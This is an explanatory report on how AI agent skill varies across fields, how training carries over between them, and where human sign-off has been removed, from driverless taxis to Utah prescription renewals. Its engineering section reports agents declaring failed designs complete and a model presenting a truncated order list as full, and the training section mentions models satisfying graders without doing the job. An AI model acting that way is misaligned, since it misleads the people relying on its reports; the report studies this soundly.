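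On science questions, maths contests and programming, AI systems had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, where an agent operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. METR mentions clumsy tools as a possible cause, since more than 75% of sampled failures on OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, involved inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text.

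To see how short these horizons were, take the OSWorld figures that Epoch AI gives. People took a median of about 112 seconds per task, and the best AI systems at the time scored just over 40%. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it assumed a slope β of 0.6, the average on its own tasks. METR measures this β per doubling of task length, which brings a factor of ln 2 (about 0.69) into the formula for the time horizon. Rearranged, the formula gives

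h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(ln 2 / β)

If every task took 112 seconds, a 40% score would mean a horizon of about 70 seconds, or about 85 seconds with a β of 1. But at a score of 10%, the same change in β would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The estimates for early, weak systems, and the growth rate that depends on them, are therefore much less certain.

The gap becomes easier to interpret as a delay. If the horizon in the weaker field is r times shorter and doubles every d months, it will reach the stronger field's present level after

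d × log₂(r)

months. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings and a factor of 100 is 6.6.

| Doubling time | Delay if 40 times shorter | Delay if 100 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 37 months | 47 months |
| 20 months | 106 months | 133 months |

METR estimated that computer use lagged by about two years, which matches the four-month row. A lag of that length, counted from March 2025, would put computer-use agents at the level METR measured for programming sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. Programming agents will have improved by then, so the gap between the fields would be as wide as before.

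The delay stays constant only if both fields grow steadily and at the same rate. The last row uses the slowest growth METR found, for Tesla's driver-assistance system, whose horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR calculated that horizon from the distance cars travelled before the driver had to take over. It lacked suitable data for Waymo but thinks Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. At Tesla's pace, a gap that computer use might close in two years would take about a decade to close.

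The evidence that AI skill grows equally across fields is mixed. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers rated how well older and newer models did the same tasks from many kinds of jobs, and success rose by a similar amount in most job families. But METR had only one clear example of a field with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether such fields generally catch up or stagnate. It also suspects that people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would make growth look faster than it is.

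These measurements are old for a fast-moving subject, but *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* is still METR's main source on the question, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) repeats its figure of 40 to 100. On its tracker of current models, METR says it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

### Engineering design

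Professional engineering is a useful test because it combines programming with geometry, physics and specialised software. For *EngiWorld*, Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,301 tasks for 26 programs used for work such as designing mechanical parts, laying out circuit boards and modelling buildings. They tested seven AI models on 306 of the tasks. Their software opens the agent's files and checks that the design is valid, for instance that its dimensions are right and its circuits connect properly, rather than comparing it with a reference answer. Most tasks count as solved only if the design passes every check.

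Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 38.6. All seven models scored zero on 129 of the tasks. The models did best at 3D graphics and worst at preparing designs for machine tools, where none scored more than 12.5. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 weren't tested.

The agents did far worse when a design had to pass through several programs. Only 6 of 168 such runs succeeded. With the same software and models, the agents scored just 11% of what they scored on tasks in a single program. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into the next program. In another, the agent gave a column in a data file the wrong name, so the next program couldn't use it.

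Gao and colleagues then gave the agents four of the same design problems without prescribing the software or the steps. Of 28 runs, 13 succeeded, compared with none of 28 before. The agents could evidently solve some of these problems, but not with the required software and steps. Many engineers can't choose their own method, because a colleague or a supplier needs the file in a particular format.

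The results also show that skill can carry over unevenly between two ways of doing similar work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.3 on tasks it could do by typing commands, almost as much as Opus 5, but only 2.0 on tasks that required a mouse and a screen. The rank correlation between the seven models' scores on the two kinds of task is only about 0.36, half of Epoch's median. With so few models the figure is very uncertain, but it fits Epoch's warning about comparing models released close together.

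Screens are no longer such a large handicap for the best model. Opus 5 scored 40.5 on the screen tasks and 48.6 on the others. This doesn't mean the gap METR found has closed, because the two sets contain different tasks and the scores aren't time horizons. Many of the other agents ran out of permitted steps on the screen tasks, since clicking through a program takes far more steps than running a script.

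When the strongest models failed, they usually declared the task complete, which made the failure harder to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 87% of its failures and Opus 5 in 74%. One agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part and reported that the design met every requirement. An engineer who trusted such reports because the agent was good at programming would send faulty parts to be made.

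### Programming industrial robots

In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, Fares and Herbold (2026) studied a job that seems much closer to ordinary programming. Engineers at AKE Technologies, a German company, program factory robots in RAPID, a language that the manufacturer ABB designed for its own machines. They check the robots' movements in a visual simulation. Four engineers with at least seven years' experience took part on two days, eight weeks apart, though one missed the second day. They did six kinds of realistic task, once with an AI agent and once without.

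Within the time limit, the engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. Their team leader also rated the robots' behaviour worse when the engineers had used the agent, but he knew when they had used it.

Three of the four successes with the agent came on the same repetitive task, writing the movements between every pair of positions in both directions. Ten positions require 90 of these simple routines. The agent, which could read the code but not see the simulation, was much less help with stacking batteries or reversing a path. Those tasks require understanding how the robot moves in space.

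The study provides little evidence about the best models. Its agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, a 2025 model that AKE could run on its own server, because its customers' data was too confidential to send to an outside provider. A newer model might have done much better. Still, AKE's situation is common enough to matter. A company that can't use the best models gains nothing from their wider skills until it can run similar models in-house.

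Inexperience explains part of the result too. The engineers asked the agent to make even trivial changes, such as removing a comma, and it often rewrote large parts of the program. In long conversations, it then abandoned solutions that had been correct. The engineer who used AI most was the only one to finish a task with the agent on the second day. Fares and Herbold don't claim that results from four people apply to the whole profession, and they expect productivity to improve with practice.

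### Why some work lags behind

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* attributes the rapid progress in software to four conditions. The agent can read and write everything it needs as text, tests quickly show whether the result is right, there is plenty of training data, and developers can easily copy and reset the environment in which an agent practises. The paper says competence has spread to other work where developers could create these conditions, and lags where the conditions are weaker.

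This fits the robot programmers well. RAPID is a niche language, so models have probably seen much less of it than of popular languages. The engineers also judge the result by watching a simulated robot. Writing the 90 routines comes closest to ordinary coding, because the engineers can specify exactly what they want. In EngiWorld, too, agents did worst when they had to rely on screens or on a file that worked in one program but not in the next.

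Robots are a partial exception. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites an early evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra beat purpose-trained systems on many robot benchmarks without special training, even though physical work weakens all four conditions. But many of these tests stop the clock while the model computes. For one benchmark, a report estimated an average of 55 minutes of computation for 8 to 76 seconds of movement, which would be too slow for most production lines.

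If these conditions matter, a profession is often too broad a category for predicting what an agent can do. Some tasks in an accounts department resemble coding, such as matching an invoice to an order, where the records are text and software can check the totals. The same department also settles disputes over damaged goods, where some of the evidence may be in a warehouse and nobody knows for weeks whether the settlement was a good one. The broad mix of office work in GDPval and APEX-Agents can hide the same differences. A company would learn more from testing an agent on fifty of its own disputes than from the agent's average score in accounting.

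## Will carry-over improve with later models?

Training a model in one field often makes it better in others, but nobody has shown that this effect grows with each new generation of models. In experiments, skill carries over best between tasks that require similar ways of working, and training in one field sometimes makes a model worse in another.

### How models learn a profession

A developer first trains a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model something about almost every profession that people write about. The text will include a lot about bookkeeping, but pretraining gives the model no practice in closing a company's books at the end of a month.

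The developer then gives it practice. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself and a grader scores the results. A common method called GRPO has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with each other:

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the score of one attempt, m the average score of the group and s its standard deviation. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive A, and less likely to repeat the rest. If an invoice agent succeeds in 4 of 16 attempts, each success has an A of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, they all have the same score and the agent learns nothing. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training agents, therefore leaves out tasks that the model always or never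 solves. This and one other filter cut 10,000 practice tasks to about 2,000.

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of tasks and a cheap, accurate grader, which is why developers started with maths and code. A program can compare a maths answer with the known solution or run tests on a piece of code, and the resulting scores are called verifiable rewards. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, Guru, of problems with verifiable rewards in six fields. They kept about a third of the original maths problems but fewer than 2% of the science questions. They filtered science more strictly because the data was worse and the open-ended answers had to be marked by an AI model, which is less dependable than a program.

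There is no single correct version of a legal memo or a treatment plan, so developers can grade a model's attempt with a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer, and labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Rubrics give partial credit, so the model being trained can learn from a group of attempts even if none of them fully succeeds. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that rubrics can also penalise bad reasoning behind a correct answer.

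Simulated workplaces extend the method to jobs with many steps. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated online retailer of computer parts that their employer, Surge AI, built. An agent handles customer support using 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, and an AI judge checks its answers against rubrics written by experts. The simulation includes some of the difficulties of real office work, such as a search tool that returns at most ten results. When GPT-5.2 had to find all November orders for a product, the tool returned ten, going back only to 18 November, and the model reported them as the full list.

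Rubric grading has several weaknesses:

- A model can learn to satisfy the grader without doing the job. A grader that accepts hedged answers, as the first APEX-Agents checker did, would reward hedging in training.
- Partial credit can reward useless work, such as an invoice booked to the wrong account.
- The rubric itself may be wrong. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, have an agent attempt each new practice task and work out whether the agent, the task or the rubric caused each lost mark. They discard a task if the same fault remains after three rounds of checking.
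- Experts disagree, as the GDPval graders often did, so a rubric from one of them may partly teach the model that person's taste.

### From maths to other fields

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models and found that most that did well in maths had not carried their gains over to other fields. They then trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B on maths problems alone, one by reinforcement learning and another by imitating a larger model's solutions.

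| Average score | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

The 51.0 is the average of the four test scores that Huan and colleagues list, although they print the average as 60.0. About two-thirds of the improvement in other reasoning came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The copy that learned by imitation improved just as much on that test, so the original model may mainly have needed to learn how to present its answers. On medical questions, the score rose only from 37.6 to 40.2.

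Cheng, Hao and colleagues tested transfer in more directions by training Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one field at a time and testing them in all six. Performance in maths, code and science improved after training in other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do and answering questions about tables improved much less unless the model trained on them directly. The researchers suspect that pretraining had already taught the models a great deal of maths, code and science, which practice in any field could bring out. If so, transfer will be weakest in professions that people rarely write about. The pattern was nearly the same for models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so increasing the model's size did not noticeably widen the range of fields that benefited.

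Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the maths experiment with two different models and got less consistent results. Training on the same 48,000 problems improved both Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B at maths, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. Improvement in the field a model was trained on therefore doesn't show developers that it has improved elsewhere.

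They explain this by the strategies that training favours. In their simplified theory, S is the set of strategies that training supports most strongly for a new task, and M is the set that actually solves it. After training, the chance that the model picks a strategy that works is

P(S and M) / P(S)

where both probabilities are those of the original model. As an invented example, an accounting agent might start by searching the records 50% of the time, asking a colleague 30% and redoing the calculation 20%. Training then favours searching and calculating. On a new task that only a fresh calculation can solve, its chance of choosing well rises from 20% to 0.2/0.7, or 29%. On one that only a colleague can answer, it falls from 30% to zero. The theory describes an extreme case, since real training usually makes the other strategies rarer without eliminating them. In the experiment, the average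 number of different strategies Qwen used on a question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

### Training agents in one workplace and testing them in another

Maths problems are a poor substitute for office work, which requires tools and many steps that depend on one another. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a model trained on reasoning without tool use did much worse on most agent benchmarks than a comparable Qwen model, and that adding examples of tool use closed much of the gap.

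Training in a simple environment can make a model worse at other tasks. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), training a small model on BabyAI, a grid-world game, cut its score on a simulated shopping site from 28.59 to 10.25, though training in several other environments helped on average. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) also reports that training in one environment often lowers scores in others. Training carries over better between similar tasks. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a model to haggle on one simulated marketplace raised its score on another from 0.174 to 0.491, while training it to schedule meetings made it worse at haggling.

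Experiments with more realistic work have had better results. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, with no software engineering. Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6 on 1,000 of their customer-support tasks. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model to imitate 2,852 examples of professional command-line work from 25 fields.

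| Study | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie and colleagues | Office tasks | Repairing software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Ritchie and colleagues | Office tasks | Long tasks across many programs | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Customer support | Long tasks across many programs | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Mehta and colleagues | Customer support | Retail customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
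| Zou, Ma and colleagues | Command-line work | Business automation | 5.5% | 17.2% |

The software result is the most informative because the two fields differ most. The trained model solved 77 software tasks that the original had failed but, judging by the totals, failed about 35 that the original had solved. This net gain is too large to be explained by luck in which tasks were chosen, though a second training run might give a different result.

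The model also worked differently after training. It ran formal tests in 73.3% of its software repair attempts, up from 37.5%, and its changes added about a quarter as many lines as before. Its office work improved in a similar way. When calculating how often clicks led to store visits, the original model divided the numbers the wrong way round, noticed that some rates exceeded 100% and carried on. The trained model divided them correctly.

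The experiment doesn't show that office work taught the model to program, because it could already program. Before reinforcement learning, it was also trained to imitate 3,000 attempts at the office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. Some of Kimi's careful habits may have come from training on software. Ritchie and colleagues didn't compare the result with an equal amount of software training, so they can't say how much of the benefit carried over. Their employer, Surge AI, gains if practice in its simulated workplaces is widely useful.

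### The case that transfer will improve

Most professional work requires an agent to plan, keep track of what it has learned, use tools and check the result. An agent that learns to check whether it has read the whole spreadsheet can use that habit in bookkeeping and insurance. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 300 training environments, argues that transfer depends on these shared demands rather than on whether the tasks belong to the same field. As developers train models on more kinds of work, a new profession is more likely to resemble something the model has practised.

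Wider training mixtures seem to help. A model trained on all six fields in the Guru data did about as well in each field as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that broad practice on visual tasks transferred, while narrow practice did harm. In *CrossEnv* (2026), agents improved on new combinations of familiar environments. The two larger models also improved on workflows of 24 to 28 tool calls, although they had practised on workflows of at most 14. The smallest model got worse at longer tasks late in training, which suggests that stronger models may gain more from the same practice.

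Some gains appear in fields that the training did not target. *AgentMercury* (2026) reports that training in simulated businesses also improved performance in maths, coding and scientific computing, although scores on a telecoms test stayed about the same. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that trained on 1,000 to 3,000 research tasks and also improved at expert reasoning.

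These results show that transfer exists, but not that it is getting stronger. The experiments used different models, training data and tests, so comparing their results by date can't establish a trend. They also used open models, because outside researchers can't retrain the leading companies' systems.

### The case that developers pay for progress field by field

General working habits are useful only if the agent also knows the field. In a simple invented model, an agent must both work carefully (probability g) and know what the job requires (probability f), so its success rate is g × f. If training in other fields raises g from 50% to 80%, success rises by 27 percentage points in a field where f is 90%, but by only 6 points where f is 20%. The agent can't improve much in the second field unless somebody supplies the missing knowledge.

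Training a model directly on a type of task can greatly improve its performance on that task. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports that training on 10,000 legal multiple-choice questions raised a small model's score on a law benchmark from 41.8 to 60.8. In the same paper, a method that also used a stronger model's answers raised the score to 67.4. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model scored about 97% on logic problems after training on them, compared with roughly 30% after training on maths or science.

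Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor supply such training by selling their experts' work to AI developers. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the categories where their customer-support model remained weak, such as monitoring computer systems, may need their own training environments. Demand for these products shows that developers expect direct training to help, but it doesn't show that transfer is weak, since a developer might buy customer-support tasks to improve agents in general.

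Experts' limited time restricts how much of this training developers can do. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that financial experts are too scarce to grade work at the scale reinforcement learning needs, and uses a small set of expert-written rubrics to score many more attempts.

AI systems can also produce the training tasks. Zhu and colleagues used one to build 20,000 tasks for 65 occupations from public files. A Qwen model trained to imitate solutions to these tasks improved from 13.4% to 25.2% on APEX-Agents. Because the training covered so many occupations, it is unclear how much of the gain came from transfer and how much from direct practice. If such tasks become cheap to produce, developers could cover every field where they can find suitable documents, and the gaps between professions could narrow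 even with little transfer. Professions that keep their files confidential would still be at a disadvantage.

Slow feedback is harder to fix by spending more money. A program can grade 16 attempts at a coding problem in minutes, but a lawyer can't try the same case 16 times, and the first result may take years. A simulated court gives faster feedback, but it rewards whatever its designers think would persuade a judge. When experienced lawyers disagree about the best strategy, more practice in the simulation won't show which of them is right.

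### Learning on the job

An agent cannot learn from general training, however extensive, that one of a company's suppliers bills twice every December. The company has to write this down, or the agent has to learn it on the job.

*GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of learning with 240 business tasks in 24 groups. Each group has its own invented company rules, such as when an invoice expires or which customers get priority. With its underlying model unchanged, an agent works through five practice tasks, writes down what it has learned and then attempts five new tasks that combine the same rules in different ways.

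Learning raised accuracy by up to 16.44 percentage points, but the best agents remained far below the 91.6% that an agent scored when it knew all the rules. The agents could therefore follow most of the rules once they knew them, but had more trouble discovering them. Part of this gap comes from how Zhou and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a group of tasks only if a trial agent improved by about 10 to 30 points after practice and still scored below 80%, which ruled out companies whose rules were easy to learn.

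Agents that studied questions alongside the correct answers improved most reliably within the same company, but their notes sometimes made them worse at other companies. Notes based on the agents' own attempts and scores transferred better. Zhou and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered more than the method of writing notes, which somewhat supports the view that later models will learn better on the job. An agent that learned a company's rules in a week would need much less help from its developer, even if little of its skill came from other professions.

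### A test that could settle the question

If next year's best model scores 20 points higher in both programming and bookkeeping, the scores alone won't show why its bookkeeping improved. Its gains in programming may have carried over, or the developer may have bought 5,000 bookkeeping tasks to train it on. A company that needs a bookkeeping agent has no reason to care which happened, but the difference matters a great deal to a small profession that no developer has paid to cover, because any improvement there would have to come from carry-over.

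For a convincing test, a developer would first have to agree to keep one profession, such as loss adjusting (assessing insurance claims), out of practice training for several generations of models. It would leave out the profession's tasks, rubrics and simulated workplaces, as well as examples of other AI models doing the work. It couldn't realistically remove every mention of insurance from pretraining, so it would also have to test each model before practice training began.

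Loss adjusters would write new tasks for each generation of models and keep them private, so that no developer could train on them. An automated method like Zhou and colleagues' could add invented company rules that no model has seen in pretraining.

The test would then compare older and newer models at the same coding score, for instance by stopping the newer model's training early. Otherwise a newer model might do better at loss adjusting only because it had become a better programmer, with no change in how well that skill carries over. The developer would also train a separate copy of each model directly on loss adjusting, with the same training budget. The share of the possible gain that carried over would be

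(score after training in other fields − score before) / (score after direct training − score before)

The table gives invented results for two models that both score 60% in coding after training in other fields.

| Loss-adjusting score | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Before practice training | 20% | 30% |
| After training in other fields | 26% | 42% |
| After direct training | 40% | 50% |
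| Share that carried over | 30% | 60% |

The share has doubled here, so transfer has improved. If the newer model had scored 36% after training in other fields, the share would have stayed at 30%. Its score would still be ten points above the older model's, but only because pretraining gave it a better start. With only 100 tasks, chance could easily produce the older model's gain of six points, so the test would need several hundred. It would also need more than one profession, since loss adjusting might resemble work that the models had practised.

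None of the experiments so far meets all these conditions. Outside researchers could run a cheaper version with open models, but they would control only the training they added, not the original developer's training. For the strongest systems, only the developers can keep a profession out of training, and outsiders would need access to the training records to confirm this.

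## Where has human sign-off been removed, and what did that take?

The AI systems that already work without human sign-off do narrow jobs, so broad skills aren't a requirement. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in American cities, and clinics use AI to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor reading the images. Utah has allowed a company's software to renew prescriptions, but doctors were still approving every renewal in August 2026. Even this limited progress required restricted permits, tests and a company that could be held liable for mistakes.

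### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. It offered the service in 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California, the cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). They drive only in areas Waymo has mapped, and the company extends these piece by piece. In October, it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

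California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and putting the cars into public use. A company must show, among other things, that its cars can stop safely on their own if something fails, and that it can pay $5 million in claims. It doesn't have to prove a particular crash rate first, so most of the evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers comes from driving done after Waymo removed the safety drivers.

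El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The table combines El Español's figures with Waymo's own. Its first three rows are approximate because they are calculated from published rates, differences and percentages.

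| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Airbag opened | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |

Waymo calculated these reductions itself, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a reduction, of 68% in police-reportable crashes over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Austin was the exception, where Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads, so the record is little evidence of how they would perform elsewhere. It is also too short to compare deaths alone, because at the American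 rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have only about three over Waymo's whole distance.

Remote workers still give advice when the software requests it, for instance at a blocked street, but the software keeps control of the car. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. One person can cover about 40 cars because a car on a city street can usually wait for an answer. Someone injured in a crash has no driver to sue but can claim against the company.

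Regulators can also withdraw permission. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, after three of its cars entered a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. A DMV spokesman called the repeated entries into construction zones an immediate threat to public safety. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in every market but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV acted because of one specific failure, even though Waymo's average crash rate was low.

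### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment usually prevents blindness, but many people with diabetes miss their regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. The original authorisation covered adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and required a particular camera. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in 12 months.

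The maker of an autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had to pass a trial on that task. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) enrolled 900 people at ten clinics and compared the system's results with those of expert graders who had better images. The researchers decided in advance that, to pass, the system had to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

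Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients and 100 have the disease. At these rates, the system would refer 87 of the 100 and miss 13, and it would also refer 84 people without the disease. A 13% miss rate is more tolerable in screening than in checking invoices for fraud, because the disease usually develops slowly, the patient should be tested again in a year, and the alternative is often no examination at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) randomly assigned 164 young people to AI screening at their diabetes clinic or to a referral for an ordinary eye examination. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

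A clinic employee still takes the pictures, and an eye specialist examines every patient whom the system refers or whose images it can't read. Nobody checks the negative results one by one. Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system, has accepted liability for its diagnostic performance and carries malpractice insurance. The clinic remains responsible for using the system as directed and following up referrals.

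Payment for clinical AI was still changing in 2026. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a proposed Medicare category for software-based clinical services, which would include retinal AI from 2027. The law firm warns that Medicare pays per use, while most of the cost of autonomous AI comes before the first patient. A fee for every scan could therefore increase spending without clearly improving health.

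### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree with companies to suspend specific state rules while they test AI products. Its first agreement for prescriptions was with Doctronic, a telehealth company. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a new one, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

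The procedure is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose or schedule.
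3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness.
4. It either approves the renewal or sends the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists see that an AI system issued the renewal and can send it back to a doctor.

The evidence before launch was weaker than for eye screening. Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care appointments that its two founders co-wrote. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of the appointments, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. But urgent care usually starts with a new complaint, while a prescription renewal depends on whether an existing treatment is still right. The state responded by asking for evidence in stages. It did the same for Nolla Health, whose app began writing acne prescriptions in October 2026. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s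 Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's stages.

| Doctors' review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Every case, afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5% to 10% | At least 10% |

These samples are small for a safety test. If none of the first 250 renewals were dangerous, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Another 1,000 safe renewals would lower that limit to about 0.24%.

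Fierce Healthcare reports that in Doctronic's first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The 3% that neither approved made up about 2% of all requests. The software sent the other 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

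Whether 91% is good depends on how often doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical licensing board, says reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another. Nolla must reach 95% agreement before it can move to the next stage, and must never miss a patient the rules bar from a drug. A system with a true agreement rate of 91% would have about a 10% chance of reaching 95% over 100 patients by luck.

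About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no serious safety incidents but said the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the cautious version's approval records would then be weaker evidence for the new one.

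The agreement doesn't stop injured patients from suing Doctronic. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the company has malpractice insurance under which the software is held to the same standard as a physician. But Michelle Mello of Stanford University finds the contract unclear about who is responsible for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state has since asked for clearer liability terms, and FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* says a newer renewal pilot has clearer provisions from the start.

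### A customer-service reversal

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, relied less on people in customer service for a time, then started hiring again. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did work equivalent to that of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that the average enquiry took less than two minutes, down from eleven.

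In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting staff so that customers could always reach a person, though its AI assistant still handled most of the chats.

Average satisfaction can hide this kind of failure. Suppose customers rate human agents 4.5 out of 5. If the assistant gets 4.6 on the easiest 90% of chats and 3.6 on the rest, its average is also 4.5. The customers with difficult problems are worse off, and they may have the most money at stake. We can't tell from Klarna's published averages whether this happened, but the quality problem that its chief executive later described didn't show up in them. Customers could already ask for a human in 2024, so that option seems not to have been enough without the staff to make it work well.

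### Where the law requires a person

Better performance may not end human oversight if the law requires it for reasons other than accuracy. In September 2026, California banned employers from firing workers based on an AI decision alone. Even if a system judged misconduct more accurately than managers do, a manager would still have to make the decision. That gives the worker someone who can listen to their explanation and be held accountable for the decision.

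Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of decision but is less strict about each one. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. In most cases, they may supervise the system without approving each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing and border control are exempt from this two-person check.

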